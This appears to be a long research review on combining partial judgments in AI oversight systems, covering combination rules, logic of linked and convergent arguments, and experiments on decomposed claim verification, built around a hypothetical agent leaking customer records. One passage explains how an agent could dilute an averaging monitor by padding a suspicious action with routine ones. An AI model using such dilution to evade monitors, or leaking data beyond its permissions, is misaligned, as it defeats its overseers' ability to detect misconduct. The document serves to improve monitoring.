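# How oversight systems should combine partial judgments when no single piece of evidence suffices

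## Partial judgments and the ways premises support a claim

An oversight system for artificial intelligence consists of the people, models and rules that together decide whether an AI's output or conduct is acceptable. It may have to review an essay with forty factual statements, or the overnight log of an agent, an AI model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. Many systems break the question into parts, have a monitor judge each part, and merge the results. A monitor is a model or person that reads evidence and returns a score or a verdict. The claim is the statement that the system must finally accept or reject, and its premises are the smaller statements that support it, which the monitor judges separately. The combination rule is the formula or procedure that turns these partial judgments into one. The right rule depends on how the premises support the claim, which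 varies from case to case.

### Splitting, judging and combining

Automated fact-checking shows the procedure clearly. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) divides it into four stages. A language model breaks a text into sub-claims. A search of Wikipedia or Google then collects evidence for each one, and a verifier model scores, from 0 to 1, how well the evidence supports it. Finally, a formula merges the scores. Hu and colleagues use the harmonic mean, an average that a single low score pulls down sharply, and count a text as supported if the result is above 0.5.

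Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, write the same procedure in symbols. A claim C splits into sub-claims s₁ to sₘ. Each sub-claim sⱼ has its own evidence Eⱼ and a label yⱼ, which is true, false or unverified. The verdict is then

Y = f(C, (s₁, E₁, y₁), …, (sₘ, Eₘ, yₘ)),

where f is the combination rule. In this form f takes in the original claim and all the evidence as well as the labels, and in their experiments f is itself a language model that reads the lot. A plain average or minimum takes in only the scores. Whatever the sub-claims and the evidence contained beyond those scores has gone by the time such a rule applies.

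Designers split judgments for practical reasons. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026) point out in *Prosa* that a single overall score forces the judge to weigh many things at once, hides the reasons behind the number, and requires a strong model to do the weighing reliably. A verdict on one narrow criterion is easier to get. Rubric judging, a common way to grade chatbot answers, combines many such verdicts. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a model answers K yes-or-no questions about a response, each independently, and the final score is a weighted average of the answers. Most systems give every question the same weight, 1/K.

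*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version. The system turns an agent's finished work into a graph showing which claims rely on which, and attaches a list of checks to each claim. One language-model role proposes how to carry out a check, another runs it and a third reviews the result. An ordinary program then combines the results, giving each intermediate claim the weakest status found among its own checks and the claims it relies on. The system was tested on 36 command-line tasks, each with five recorded attempts by an agent, some passing and some failing. It ranked a passing attempt first or tied for first on 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a verifier that used the same model to score transcripts. The gain may not come from splitting the judgment into parts, since the new system also inspects the files the agent left behind, while the older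 one reads only the transcript.

### The records example

Suppose a company runs an AI agent with access to its customer database. The oversight system must judge the claim that the agent sent customer records to an outside firm that isn't allowed to hold them. The logs provide three premises, each shown here with two scores invented for this example.

| Premise | Truth score | Support score |
|---|---|---|
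| A. The agent exported customer records to a file at 14:02 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| B. The agent uploaded a file to server S at 14:10 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| C. Server S belongs to a firm not allowed to hold such records | 0.8 | 0.04 |

A truth score is a monitor's estimate of the chance that a premise is true. A support score measures how strongly one premise, taken alone, supports the claim, from 0 for no support to 1 for conclusive support. The two scores can differ widely. For example, the monitor is 90 per cent sure that the export took place, but the export is almost no evidence of wrongdoing, because an agent with this job may export records every day for back-ups and reports. The same is true of the upload. A firm's ownership of a server is hardly evidence about the agent at all.

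A linking relation would connect the premises. In this case, it is that the uploaded file is the exported one. In version 1 of the example, the two files are the same and the claim is true. In version 2, the agent uploaded a public price list, so the claim is false even though A, B and C still hold. The six numbers in the table are the same in both versions.

No rule that works from those numbers alone can distinguish the two versions. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026), a study of what AI agents write into their long-term memory, proves this more generally. If two candidate statements differ only in a relation that the verifier's input format leaves out, the verifier must give both the same score, because identical inputs give identical outputs. Liu and Zhao add that a scoring procedure could return a single number and still be right if it took in all the evidence.

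Existing monitors differ in which of the two scores they produce, and their designers do not always specify it. The fact-checkers that Hu and colleagues tested return something close to a truth score for each sub-claim. A monitor that looks for misuse usually returns a support score, because it rates how suspicious one action or conversation is. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains on its Alignment Science Blog why such a score was not enough for monitoring agents that operate computers. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing an interface or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Standard classifiers look for individually harmful interactions, and a single click is not harmful on its own. Anthropic therefore summarised individual interactions first and then examined the summaries together.

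### Four ways premises bear on a claim

Premises give separate support when each counts for the claim on its own, so that the pieces add up. For example, an employee of the outside firm reports receiving the records, and a network monitor caught customer names being sent out. If the employee is lying, the network capture still counts as much as before. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, describes a disagreement about how far such pieces add up. The philosopher John Pollock held that a conclusion is only as well justified as the strongest separate argument for it, while Selinger holds that each new independent argument removes some of the remaining doubt. On Selinger's scale, where ½ is neutral, two arguments rated ¾ each come to ⅞ together, but on Pollock's view they stay at ¾. Hitchcock regards the dispute as a clash of intuitions that no known argument resolves.

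Elements are conditions that must all hold for the claim to be true. "The agent destroyed data without permission" is true only if the agent deleted the data, no copy survives, and nobody authorised the deletion. *TRUST Agents* (2026), a system for detecting fake news, handles such claims by having the model that splits a claim into parts also return a logical formula connecting them. An "and" in the formula requires every part to hold, while an "or" requires only one.

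In a chain, the conclusion of one step is the premise of the next. *Walton on Argument Structure* (Goddu, 2007) gives the example that the temperature has dropped below freezing, so the water on the roads has frozen, so George should not drive home tonight. If a step fails, the conclusion loses the support that ran through it but may still be true. George is also very tired, which is a reason to stay whatever the roads are like. Sun and colleagues apply this idea by exempting the final claim from the weakest-status rule. An error in the agent's reasoning removes one line of support for the result, but their system judges the result itself by checks drawn up from the task description alone.

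Premises give joint support when together they support a claim but each alone gives it little or no support. A, B and C are the standard example. Liu and Zhao give a smaller one, the statement that a user moved to Boston because of a new job. The record may show both the move and the job but nothing that connects them. They also found a real case in which a model added an unsupported connection. A conversation history described a woman who hoped to found a sports academy and mentioned, separately, that she had a supportive circle of friends and contacts. The memory-writing model recorded that she was already building the academy and that this circle supported the effort.

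Joint support differs from a list of elements, though the two can look alike once somebody writes the linking relation down. If "the uploaded file is the exported one" is added as a fourth premise, the four together do establish the claim. But elements follow from what the claim means, so a designer can list them before any evidence arrives, and the claim cannot be true without every one of them. The claim could be true without premise A, because the agent could have copied records straight from the database to the server without exporting a file first. The linking relation could not have been listed in advance, since it concerns two particular files that happened to appear in the logs. Somebody has to notice that it is needed. Splitting makes this easy to miss, and Hu and colleagues count lost causal, comparative and contrastive relations among the errors that splitting introduces.

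### Linked and convergent arguments

Theorists of argument have studied the same contrast since the 1970s. In a 1977 logic textbook, Stephen Thomas called premises "linked" if they need one another to support a conclusion, and "convergent", a term from an earlier textbook by Monroe Beardsley, if they support it independently. Freeman (1998), in *Argument Structure And Disciplinary Perspective*, uses two arguments against the death penalty to show why the distinction matters to an evaluator. The convergent argument lists four objections: there is no evidence that the death penalty deters, it cannot restore the victim, a wrongful execution is beyond redress, and it signals that brutality is an option for the state. Without the point about deterrence, the other three objections remain. The linked argument has two premises: capital punishment signals that brutality is an option for the state,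 and brutality must never be one. If either premise is false, the other gives hardly any reason for the conclusion.

Telling the two apart in less tidy cases has proved hard. Douglas Walton collected five tests from the literature, and Yu (2025) sets them out for arguments with two premises in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*. In four of them, the analyst either supposes that one premise is false or merely sets it aside as unproven, and then checks either whether the conclusion has lost all support or whether it no longer has enough. Each combination is a separate test, and a yes means the argument is linked. Under the fifth test, an argument is linked if the premises together are much stronger than each is separately.

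When extended to three premises, the tests give different results for the records example. The fifth test classifies it as linked, because three premises that give almost no support separately make a serious case together: a barred firm received a file from the agent eight minutes after the agent exported customer data. The tests of insufficient support also classify it as linked. But the tests that require a loss of all support, read strictly, classify it as convergent, because A still contributes its 0.05 when B is set aside.

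Yu has two objections to the tests. The first is that they confuse an argument's structure with the truth of its premises. "An air conditioner is cheaper than a fan and easier to install, so it is better" clearly offers two separate reasons. But both are false, so neither gives any support, and a test based on lost support will classify the argument as linked. The second objection is that the result can depend on which premise the analyst sets aside. If only one premise suffices by itself, the argument counts as linked when the analyst sets that premise aside and as convergent when the analyst sets aside the other.

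In 2011, Freeman proposed a test based on relevance instead of strength. A premise is relevant if some accepted rule of inference leads from it to the conclusion, and linked premises are relevant only as a group. This fits the records example well, because no sensible rule leads from "the agent uploaded a file" to "the agent leaked customer records". Yu finds this proposal inconsistent too, because the same premise can appear in both a linked argument and a convergent one, and would then be both irrelevant and relevant to the same conclusion. Yu would instead count how many standard patterns of argument, such as the appeal to an expert, the premises can fill. The argument is linked if the premises fill only one pattern, and fill it only once. This method classifies the argument without judging strength, so it gives an oversight system no number to work with.

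Hitchcock finds the distinction useful because an evaluator can weigh convergent reasons one at a time, but thinks it is futile to test for linkage by asking what happens when a premise is set aside or proves false. Hitchcock treats linked and convergent as ways of supporting a claim and only secondarily as types of argument, and a given case may not be definitely one or the other. Most of the tests also require the analyst to evaluate the argument before classifying it, although the classification was supposed to guide the evaluation. For linked support, Hitchcock recommends judging the status of each premise first and then how strongly the premises, with those statuses, jointly support the conclusion. This means giving truth scores and then making one joint judgment, without support scores. Hitchcock also warns against assuming that one false premise defeats a linked argument. Adding "Mars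 is an asteroid" to a sound two-premise proof that Mars has no life leaves the proof as good as it was. Goddu, who is sceptical of the whole distinction, arrives at a similar routine: check whether the premises suffice, remove any that fail, and check again. This approach seems sounder for oversight, because an analyst does not have to classify the argument in the logs before asking how strong the case would be if the upload never happened.

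### Four questions for every method

Methods for combining partial judgments come from machine learning, law, statistics and the study of voting. They differ too much to assess with a single measure of quality, but they can be compared by asking four questions about each.

1. *Can it express joint support?* A method that can will reach a high score for a claim whose premises score 0.05, 0.05 and 0.04 alone. It must also have some place for the linking relation, or versions 1 and 2 will come out the same.

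2. *What does it assume about dependence?* Dependence is the tendency of pieces of evidence, or of monitors' errors, to occur together. If premises A and B both come from one log and somebody has tampered with it, both may be wrong at once, and two truth scores of 0.9 are then worth less than two from unconnected sources. Selinger's formula, for one, holds only for arguments whose premises are independent of one another.

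3. *Does it keep missing evidence apart from evidence against?* A lost upload log is a different finding from a log that shows no upload, though a score of 0.1 could stand for either. Sun and colleagues record four outcomes for a check: it holds, it is refuted, it is unavailable because nobody could run it in the captured environment, or it failed to complete. Liu and Zhao have their annotators answer two separate questions, whether the evidence establishes a statement and whether it establishes the opposite. Two noes mean "insufficient evidence".

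4. *What numbers must someone supply?* An equal-weight average needs nothing beyond the scores and a threshold. A weighted one needs a weight for every premise. A full account of joint support could need a number for every possible group of premises, which is 7 numbers for three premises and 1,023 for ten, and somebody has to get them from data or from judgment.

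## What the minimum, the maximum and the average compute, and why they fail

The simplest combination rules take the lowest score, the highest score or the average, and compare the result with a threshold. In the records example, the support scores are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.04, and the truth scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The three rules give these results:

| Rule | Result on support scores | Result on truth scores |
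|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.047 | 0.87 |
| Maximum | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Suppose the system accepts a claim that scores above 0.5. None of the three rules raises an alarm on the support scores, even in version 1, where the agent did leak the records. All three accept the claim when applied to the truth scores, even in version 2, where the agent uploaded a public price list. Moving the threshold doesn't help. A system that raised an alarm whenever the highest support score reached 0.05 would catch version 1, but it would also raise an alarm every time the agent exported records for a back-up.

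### What each rule assumes

*Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) calls a rule conjunctive if its result never exceeds the lowest score, disjunctive if its result never falls below the highest, and internal if its result lies between the two. Conjunctive rules work like a logical "and", and disjunctive rules like an "or". The minimum gives the highest result a conjunctive rule can give, and the maximum gives the lowest result a disjunctive rule can give. Both are also internal, as is every kind of average.

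The minimum works well when a claim is true only if every one of its elements is true. Suppose a monitor assessing whether an agent destroyed data without permission is 95 per cent sure that the agent deleted the data, 90 per cent sure that no copy survives, and only 10 per cent sure that nobody authorised the deletion. The minimum is 0.1, so the system rejects the claim. The average is 0.65, and a system that relied on it would find against an agent that very likely had permission. But the minimum works badly when separate pieces of evidence support the same claim. If a network capture supports a claim that data was leaked at 0.7 and an employee's report supports it at 0.3, the minimum is 0.3, so adding the report lowers the score even though the report supports the claim.

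The maximum suits claims that a single piece of evidence can settle. If one message out of a thousand contains a customer's password, the other 999 don't matter. Hitchcock attributes to Pollock the view that the maximum is also the right rule for separate arguments. But taking the maximum leaves out corroboration, so ten unconnected reports rated 0.4 together score 0.4, the same as one.

The average suits repeated measurements of one quantity, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. It also suits overall marks for quality, where a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another, as when an essay has good arguments but poor spelling. Marichal describes this compensation as typical of internal rules. Such compensation makes no sense for the deletion claim, because certainty that the data is gone can't make up for the agent having had permission.

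Averaging also requires the gaps between grades to be meaningful. Many monitors grade suspicion on a scale such as 1 to 5, where a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Marichal explains that only the order of the values matters on such an ordinal scale, so a rule may use the minimum, the maximum or the median but not the mean. Suppose that on a three-point scale, one case has two grades of 2 and another has a 1 and a 3, so their means are equal. If the designer relabels the top grade from 3 to 10, the second case averages 5.5 and looks far worse, although the monitors' judgments are the same.

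None of the three rules can record that evidence is missing. Suppose the upload log is lost. If the system enters a truth score of 0.1 for premise B, the minimum drops to 0.1 and the average to 0.6. If it leaves B out, the minimum stays at 0.8 and the average is 0.85. The maximum is 0.9 either way. Somebody has to decide whether to enter a low score or leave the premise out, and that decision can determine the verdict.

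### The chance that every premise holds

On truth scores, the minimum is the highest possible value of the chance that A, B and C are all true, not an estimate of that chance. In 100 cases where the monitor gives these same three scores and is right as often as they imply, A is false in 10, B in 10 and C in 20. All three premises can hold in at most 80 cases, because C is false in 20, and they hold in exactly 80 if A and B are false only when C is false too. They must hold in at least 60, because the premises are false only 40 times in total, and they hold in exactly 60 if no two are ever false in the same case.

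The same reasoning works for any number of premises. With truth scores x₁ to xₙ,

max(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1), 0) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min(x₁, …, xₙ).

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves that they also hold for conditional probabilities. *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2016) shows that the individual probabilities impose no other limit, because for any value between the bounds there are events that produce it. So a designer who has only the three truth scores can't narrow the range of 0.6 to 0.8 without information about how the premises depend on each other. If the premises are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648.

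The minimum is therefore exact only under the strongest possible dependence, where the other premises fail only when the most doubtful one does. A single tampered log behind all three premises could come close to creating this dependence. With unconnected sources, the minimum is too high, and the excess grows with the number of premises. For an essay of forty statements, each with a truth score of 0.95, the minimum is still 0.95. If the statements are independent, the chance that all forty are true is about 0.13, and the lower bound is 0.

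The bounds are still useful for a list of elements. If the minimum is below the threshold, the system can reject the claim no matter how the errors are related, and if the lower bound is above the threshold, it can accept the claim. Somebody needs to find out how the errors are related only in the cases in between.

The chance that at least one statement holds also has two bounds. It is at least the highest score, which is what the maximum computes, and at most the sum of the scores, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. The upper bound implies that the premises in the records example give little support separately. If each support score is the chance that its premise establishes the claim by itself, the chance that at least one premise does so is at most 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.14, still far below the threshold.

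Even an exact figure for A, B and C together would not settle the claim about the leak. This route to the claim also needs the linking relation L, that the uploaded file is the exported one:

P(A, B, C and L) = P(A, B and C) × P(L given A, B and C).

If the premises are independent, the first factor is 0.648 in both versions. The second factor is 1 in version 1 and 0 in version 2, and the three truth scores don't determine which value applies.

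Somebody could add L as a fourth premise. If the monitor compares the files in version 2 and gives L a truth score of 0.05, the minimum falls to 0.05 and the system rejects the claim. The average falls only to 0.66, so a system that averages still accepts the claim. Liu and Zhao also found that the minimum did better than the mean. When the Qwen model scored each part of a memory separately, including relations, the minimum caught 27 per cent of unsupported relations and the mean caught 10 per cent. Even the minimum caught few because the model had often scored the unsupported part too high, which no combination rule can correct.

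### How weak support lowers an average

Adding a score x to n scores with average a changes the average by (x − a)/(n + 1), so any x below a lowers the average, even if x represents real support. Suppose the network capture supports the leak claim at 0.7, which is enough for an alarm. If an employee's report then supports the claim at 0.2, the average falls to 0.45 and the alarm stops. An agent could exploit this without hiding anything by following one action rated 0.7 with nine routine actions rated 0.05, which would bring its average down to 0.115.

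People make a similar mistake. In *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making*, Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2015) define the dilution effect as a fall in belief when neutral or weakly favourable evidence joins strong evidence. They describe an early experiment by Shanteau with two boxes of beads, one 70 per cent white and 30 per cent red, the other the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one box, putting each back, and asked participants after every second bead how likely it was that the box was the mostly white one. After two white beads, the mean answer was 69.3 per cent. The next two pairs each contained one white and one red bead. Such a pair is equally probable from either box, so it should not change the answer, but the mean fell to 64.0 and then 60.6 per cent. The correct answer was 84.5 per cent throughout, so participants were too cautious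 at the start and became more so.

Hotaling and colleagues tested a form of splitting in their own experiment. Nineteen students judged which of two men a face resembled more. The faces were blends of the two men, and the researchers varied the blend separately for the top and bottom halves. In some trials they also shifted the halves apart sideways. Judgments were further from the best possible, and dilution was greater, when the halves were apart, even though they held the same information. People have far more practice with whole faces than with whole log files, though, so the benefit of seeing the parts together may be smaller in oversight.

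Adding weak arguments for a policy to a strong one can raise or lower support, depending on how weak they are. In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) showed people one strong argument for a project, three weak ones, or all four. For the renovation of a cultural centre, average support on a five-point scale was 3.88 with the strong argument alone and 4.22 with all four. For a new railway line, it fell from 3.75 to 3.47. They suggest that the weak arguments for the cultural centre were not weak enough to lower support, since readers rated them only 0.78 points below the strong one, compared with 1.31 points for the railway. A later experiment on health checks supported this explanation, as moderately strong arguments added to the effect of a strong one and clearly weak ones reduced it.

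Weak favourable evidence can also lower people's estimates when there is no strong evidence for it to dilute. The psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman asked people how likely it was that a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025 (reported in Brown University, 2011). People who first read about a $250 tax credit for buying a hybrid gave lower estimates than people who hadn't, although others rated the credit, on its own, as evidence for wider adoption. In two of the five experiments, participants could take $10 for certain or bet on an outcome for $30, and weak favourable evidence made them less willing to bet. The psychologists attribute this weak evidence effect to people focusing on the cause in front of them and neglecting other causes that could produce the same result.

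Part of the effect may be good reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022), participants judged whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, averaged more than five inches. A contestant who gained from the answer "longer" (or "shorter", in the mirror-image condition) revealed one stick. Participants then rated their belief from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. When the contestant revealed a stick of only six inches, or four in the mirror image, belief in the contestant's side fell to 34.7 among participants who expected contestants to show their best stick, but stayed at 50.1 among the rest. The first group's inference was reasonable, because if the longest stick is six inches, the other four can't be longer.

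The meaning of a weak score depends on how the evidence was selected. A score of 0.05 is reassuring if it belongs to the most suspicious item a monitor found when searching a whole log for signs of a leak, but hardly reassuring if it belongs to a single action that a sensor recorded at random. Averaging misses this difference because the score moves the average by the same amount in both cases.

Language models that weigh evidence directly seem to avoid the crudest form of the error. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured how far models changed their belief in a scientific hypothesis as findings came in. Every model's mean change was positive for supporting findings and negative for refuting ones, and most models gave inconclusive findings little weight. These are means, so individual judgments may still have gone the wrong way. Irrelevant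 material also affects models in other ways. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that Qwen-2.5 and Mistral detected harmful sentences less well as the number of sentences in the prompt grew. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model used a source document to look for errors in answers. Placing the source among two to ten irrelevant documents lowered the model's recall, the share of errors it found, by 2 to 5 percentage points. That loss is small compared with the effect of averaging, which reduces a score of 0.7 among nine scores of 0.05 to 0.115.

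### Two proofs about lost information

Liu and Zhao prove two short results that explain why better tuning won't fix these rules. The first concerns the maximum. Suppose two pieces of evidence, e₁ and e₂, together establish a statement m, but neither does so alone. A verifier V scores m against each piece separately, and the system accepts m only if the highest score exceeds a threshold t. If both scores are below t, so is the highest, and the system rejects m even though e₁ and e₂ together establish it.

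The same argument applies to the minimum, the average, the median and the harmonic mean that Hu and colleagues used, since none of them can exceed the highest score. Liu and Zhao point out that the proof doesn't apply to a verifier that scores e₁ and e₂ as a set. The proof also assumes that the verifier scores each piece correctly. A verifier that wrongly rated e₁ as strong support would accept m whether or not e₂ was present.

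The second result is the general reason why no rule could separate versions 1 and 2 by their scores, and its proof is equally short. Let m⁺ be a statement whose linking relation the evidence supports and m⁻ one whose linking relation it doesn't support. Let φ be the step that turns a statement into the verifier's input, for example by splitting it into sub-claims. If φ drops the relation and the two statements are otherwise the same, then φ(m⁺) = φ(m⁻). Any verifier that works only from this input and the evidence E has the form V(m, E) = g(φ(m), E) for some function g. It follows that

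V(m⁺, E) = g(φ(m⁺), E) = g(φ(m⁻), E) = V(m⁻, E).

The proof holds for any g, whether it is a formula, a very capable model or a committee of models that debate. If a test set consists of matched pairs, with one statement of each kind, the system accepts both members of a pair or rejects both, so it is right exactly half the time. The result no longer applies if a later step can return to the original statement. Keeping the original alongside the parts is therefore a simple precaution, provided that the later step reads it.

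### A case where single premises carry no information

In the records example, each premise gives at least a little support on its own. In some cases, the premises give support only when combined. Suppose a company requires encryption for files that leave its network and forbids it for files that stay inside, so that its virus scanner can read them. The four combinations below are equally common.

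| Destination | File | Breach of the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | Encrypted | No |
| Outside | Not encrypted | Yes |
| Inside | Encrypted | Yes |
| Inside | Not encrypted | No |

Half of all transfers break the rule, and the proportion is the same among outside transfers, inside transfers, encrypted files and unencrypted files. If a monitor has only the destination, or only the state of the file, the probability of a breach is still one half. A monitor that has both can determine with certainty whether the transfer breaks the rule. Logicians call this pattern exclusive or, because a breach occurs when one of two conditions holds but not both.

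All four rows get the same support scores, so every rule that works from those scores returns the same verdict for all of them. Weighted sums of the facts fail too. Let x be 1 if the destination is outside and y be 1 if the file is encrypted, with each 0 otherwise, and raise an alarm when ax + by exceeds a threshold t. An unencrypted file that stays inside must not raise an alarm, so t is at least 0. The two breaches must raise one, so a and b must each exceed t. But then a + b exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the system also raises an alarm for an encrypted file sent outside, which is allowed.

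Checking premises in pairs isn't always enough either. Suppose the claim is that three fair coin tosses gave an odd number of heads. Knowing any two results still leaves a one-half chance that the claim is true, so settling it takes all three.

### Weights for groups of premises

A weighted average gives a weight to each premise, and the Choquet integral also gives one to every group of premises. Researchers in decision-making use the integral to combine ratings on several criteria, and more recent methods learn the weights from data. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), for example, trains a neural network in which layers of Choquet integrals combine recognisable concepts into a prediction, and *Improving Network Anomaly Detection via Choquet-Integral-Based Feature Aggregation* (2026) applies the integral to signs of unusual network traffic.

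Write μ(S) for the weight of a group S. The empty group has weight 0, the full group has weight 1, and adding a member never lowers a group's weight. Sort the scores from lowest to highest as x₍₁₎ to x₍ₙ₎, with x₍₀₎ = 0. The Choquet integral is then

C = Σᵢ (x₍ᵢ₎ − x₍ᵢ₋₁₎) × μ(Aᵢ),

where Aᵢ is the group of premises in places i to n of the sorted list. In other words, the calculation climbs from 0 to the highest score in steps, and multiplies each step by the weight of the group whose scores reach that high.

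Michel Grabisch's *The application of fuzzy integrals in Multicriteria Decision Making* illustrates the formula with a school that marks students out of 20 in mathematics, physics and literature. Student A has 18, 16 and 10, and student C has 14, 15 and 15. With weights in the ratio 3 : 3 : 2, a weighted average puts A first, with 15.25 against 14.62, although the school would rather reward a student with no weak subject. Mathematics and physics largely measure the same talent, which the average counts twice. Grabisch therefore gives them weights of 0.45 each but only 0.5 as a pair. Literature has a weight of 0.3 alone, and the pair of literature and either science has a weight of 0.9. These weights put C first, with 14 × 1 + 1 × 0.9 = 14.9 against 10 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.45 = 13.9 for A.

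The three simple rules are special cases of this formula. If only the full group has any weight, the steps above the lowest score add nothing, and the result is the minimum. If every group except the empty one has weight 1, the result is the maximum. If a group's weight is its share of the premises, so that two premises out of three have weight ⅔, the result is the average.

Joint support corresponds to what *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (2008) calls positive interaction, where two criteria together weigh more than the sum of their separate weights. In the records example, a designer could give A, B and C the weights 0.05, 0.05 and 0.04, each pair 0.1, and all three together 1. With the truth scores, the result is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.81. If the monitor then finds that server S probably belongs to an approved firm and cuts the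 truth score of C to 0.2, the result falls to 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27, while the plain average is still 0.67. The result falls this far because the group weights reflect that an export and an upload mean little unless the recipient is barred.

*Using a new parsimonious AHP methodology combined with the Choquet integral* (2017) counts 2ⁿ − 2 of these weights for n criteria, one for every possible group except the full one, whose weight is fixed at 1. Grabisch considers finding them the main difficulty of the method, whether they come from past cases or from experts' answers. A common simplification is to allow interactions only between pairs, which leaves 10 single weights and 45 pair interactions for ten premises. But pair interactions can't represent support that comes only from three premises together. If A, B and C keep their small single weights and all three together must weigh 1,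 the three pair interactions have to supply the remaining 0.86. If they share it equally, the export and the upload get a combined weight of about 0.39 even without a barred recipient.

The formula also doesn't cover every kind of joint support, even with a weight for every group. In the encryption example, an outside destination is a breach without encryption but not with it. The outside destination alone would therefore need weight 1, and the outside destination and encryption together would need weight 0, but adding a member can never lower a group's weight.

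In the records example, the problem is the scores the formula is given. Grabisch notes that the Choquet integral always lies between the lowest and the highest score. On the support scores it is 0.041 with the weights above, and no other weights can raise it above 0.05. The formula includes the group weight of 1 for A, B and C, but multiplies it by a score of 0.04. On the truth scores the result is 0.81 in both versions. Because the full group must have weight 1, the formula also gives 1 whenever all the premises are certain. Using it therefore means assuming that the listed premises settle the claim, which is false in version 2.

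A designer who suspected this could add the linking relation, L, as a fourth premise and give the group {A, B, C} a low weight unless it also includes L. The formula would then reject version 2 if a monitor had compared the two files and scored L.

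## Experiments on checking claims piece by piece

Adding the linking relation to the list of premises helps only if a monitor can tell whether the relation holds. Several research groups have tested how well language models do this, and whether splitting a claim into parts helps or hinders them. Their tests use remembered conversations, scientific claims, rumours and summaries instead of activity logs, but the task resembles the records example. A model reads some evidence and decides whether it establishes a statement whose parts are mostly true.

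### Relations that splitting leaves out

Liu and Zhao built a test set of 512 candidate memories, short records that an AI agent might save about a user, and paired each with passages from the conversation behind it. Some memories assert a relation, such as a cause, that the passages don't support. Of the valid memories, 39 need several passages together to support them. A language model acted as the verifier, and Liu and Zhao varied only the form in which it received each memory. Even when they split a memory into parts, the verifier was given the same passages. When it scored the parts separately, the lowest score became the memory's score.

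| What the verifier judged | Qwen: unsupported relations caught | Qwen: valid multi-passage memories accepted | Gemma: unsupported relations caught | Gemma: valid multi-passage memories accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole memory | 60.8% | 84.6% | 93.7% | 92.3% |
| Each factual claim separately | 16.5% | 74.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Questions about who did what to whom | 39.2% | 56.4% | 97.5% | 20.5% |
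| Each requirement separately, relations included | 29.1% | 89.7% | 98.7% | 76.9% |
| A list of claims and links, with one verdict | 59.5% | 94.9% | not reported | 0% |

Claim-by-claim checking caught the fewest unsupported relations with both Gemma and Qwen. A third model, Llama, caught 59.5 per cent when it judged whole memories and none when it judged claims one at a time. This fits the proof that a verifier can't detect a relation that its input leaves out. But adding the relations to the input did not reliably solve the problem. When the models scored every requirement separately, including the relations, Gemma caught nearly all the unsupported relations, but Qwen caught fewer than a third. When the models gave one verdict on a list of claims and relations, Qwen did well, but Gemma rejected all 39 valid multi-passage memories.

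Replacing the minimum with another combination rule helped little. A noisy-AND is a probabilistic version of "and" in which doubts about several requirements accumulate. Applied to Qwen's separate scores, it caught 30.4 per cent of unsupported relations, only slightly more than the minimum. Qwen caught twice as many with a single verdict on the whole memory, and scoring the requirements separately meant processing 2.2 times as much text.

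Splitting a text into separate claims can also lose the order of events. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built false stories entirely from true facts. In one example, the true story is that a man is violent towards a woman, who leaves him and later goes out with someone else. The false version puts her evening out first, so it seems to provoke the violence. For their test set, MontageLie, they took 1,303 summaries of literary works and television episodes and had a model list the events in each. They shuffled each list to four different degrees, and the model then wrote a new story by adding one event at a time in the shuffled order.

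Zheng and colleagues measured how often a checker scores a true summary above a false one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. FActScore, a widely used method that splits a text into very small facts and checks each, reached 50.5 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. The same model reached 64.2 per cent when it judged the whole text, the best result among existing methods.

Their own method, DoveScore, still splits the text but adds a check on order. It sorts the facts into events and descriptions, verifies each fact, and compares the order of the verified events in the text with their order in the source. The result is

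score = α × (share of events that are true) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions that are true),

where α is the proportion of facts that are events, and the order score is 1 minus the proportion of event pairs in the wrong order. Suppose a text contains eight events and two descriptions, all true, but half of the event pairs are reversed. DoveScore gives 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, while a checker that ignores order gives 1.

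On MontageLie, DoveScore scored 65.3 per cent, far above FActScore but only one point above GPT-4o-mini's judgment of the whole text. On the subtlest stories, where 5 to 15 per cent of the pairs were reversed, it scored 57.9 per cent, slightly below the whole-text judgment's 58.6 per cent. The formula partly explains this, because a story with so few reversed pairs still gets an order score of at least 0.85. DoveScore also restores only the order of events, not other relations between them. In the records example, the upload follows the export in both versions, so the order score is perfect even when the uploaded file is a price list.

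### Plausible premises mislead whole-claim judgments too

Judging a claim as a whole is better than losing the relation between its parts, but it can fail badly when all the parts of a false claim appear in the evidence. Liu and Zhao tested this with 70 families of matched examples. Each family had a valid and an invalid memory, with the relevant evidence either close together or scattered through the conversation. In the invalid scattered cases, the passages contained plausible premises but nothing to support the relation between them, much as in version 2 of the records example. Qwen caught only 8.6 per cent of these invalid memories when it judged them whole, and 11.4 per cent when it was given a list of requirements.

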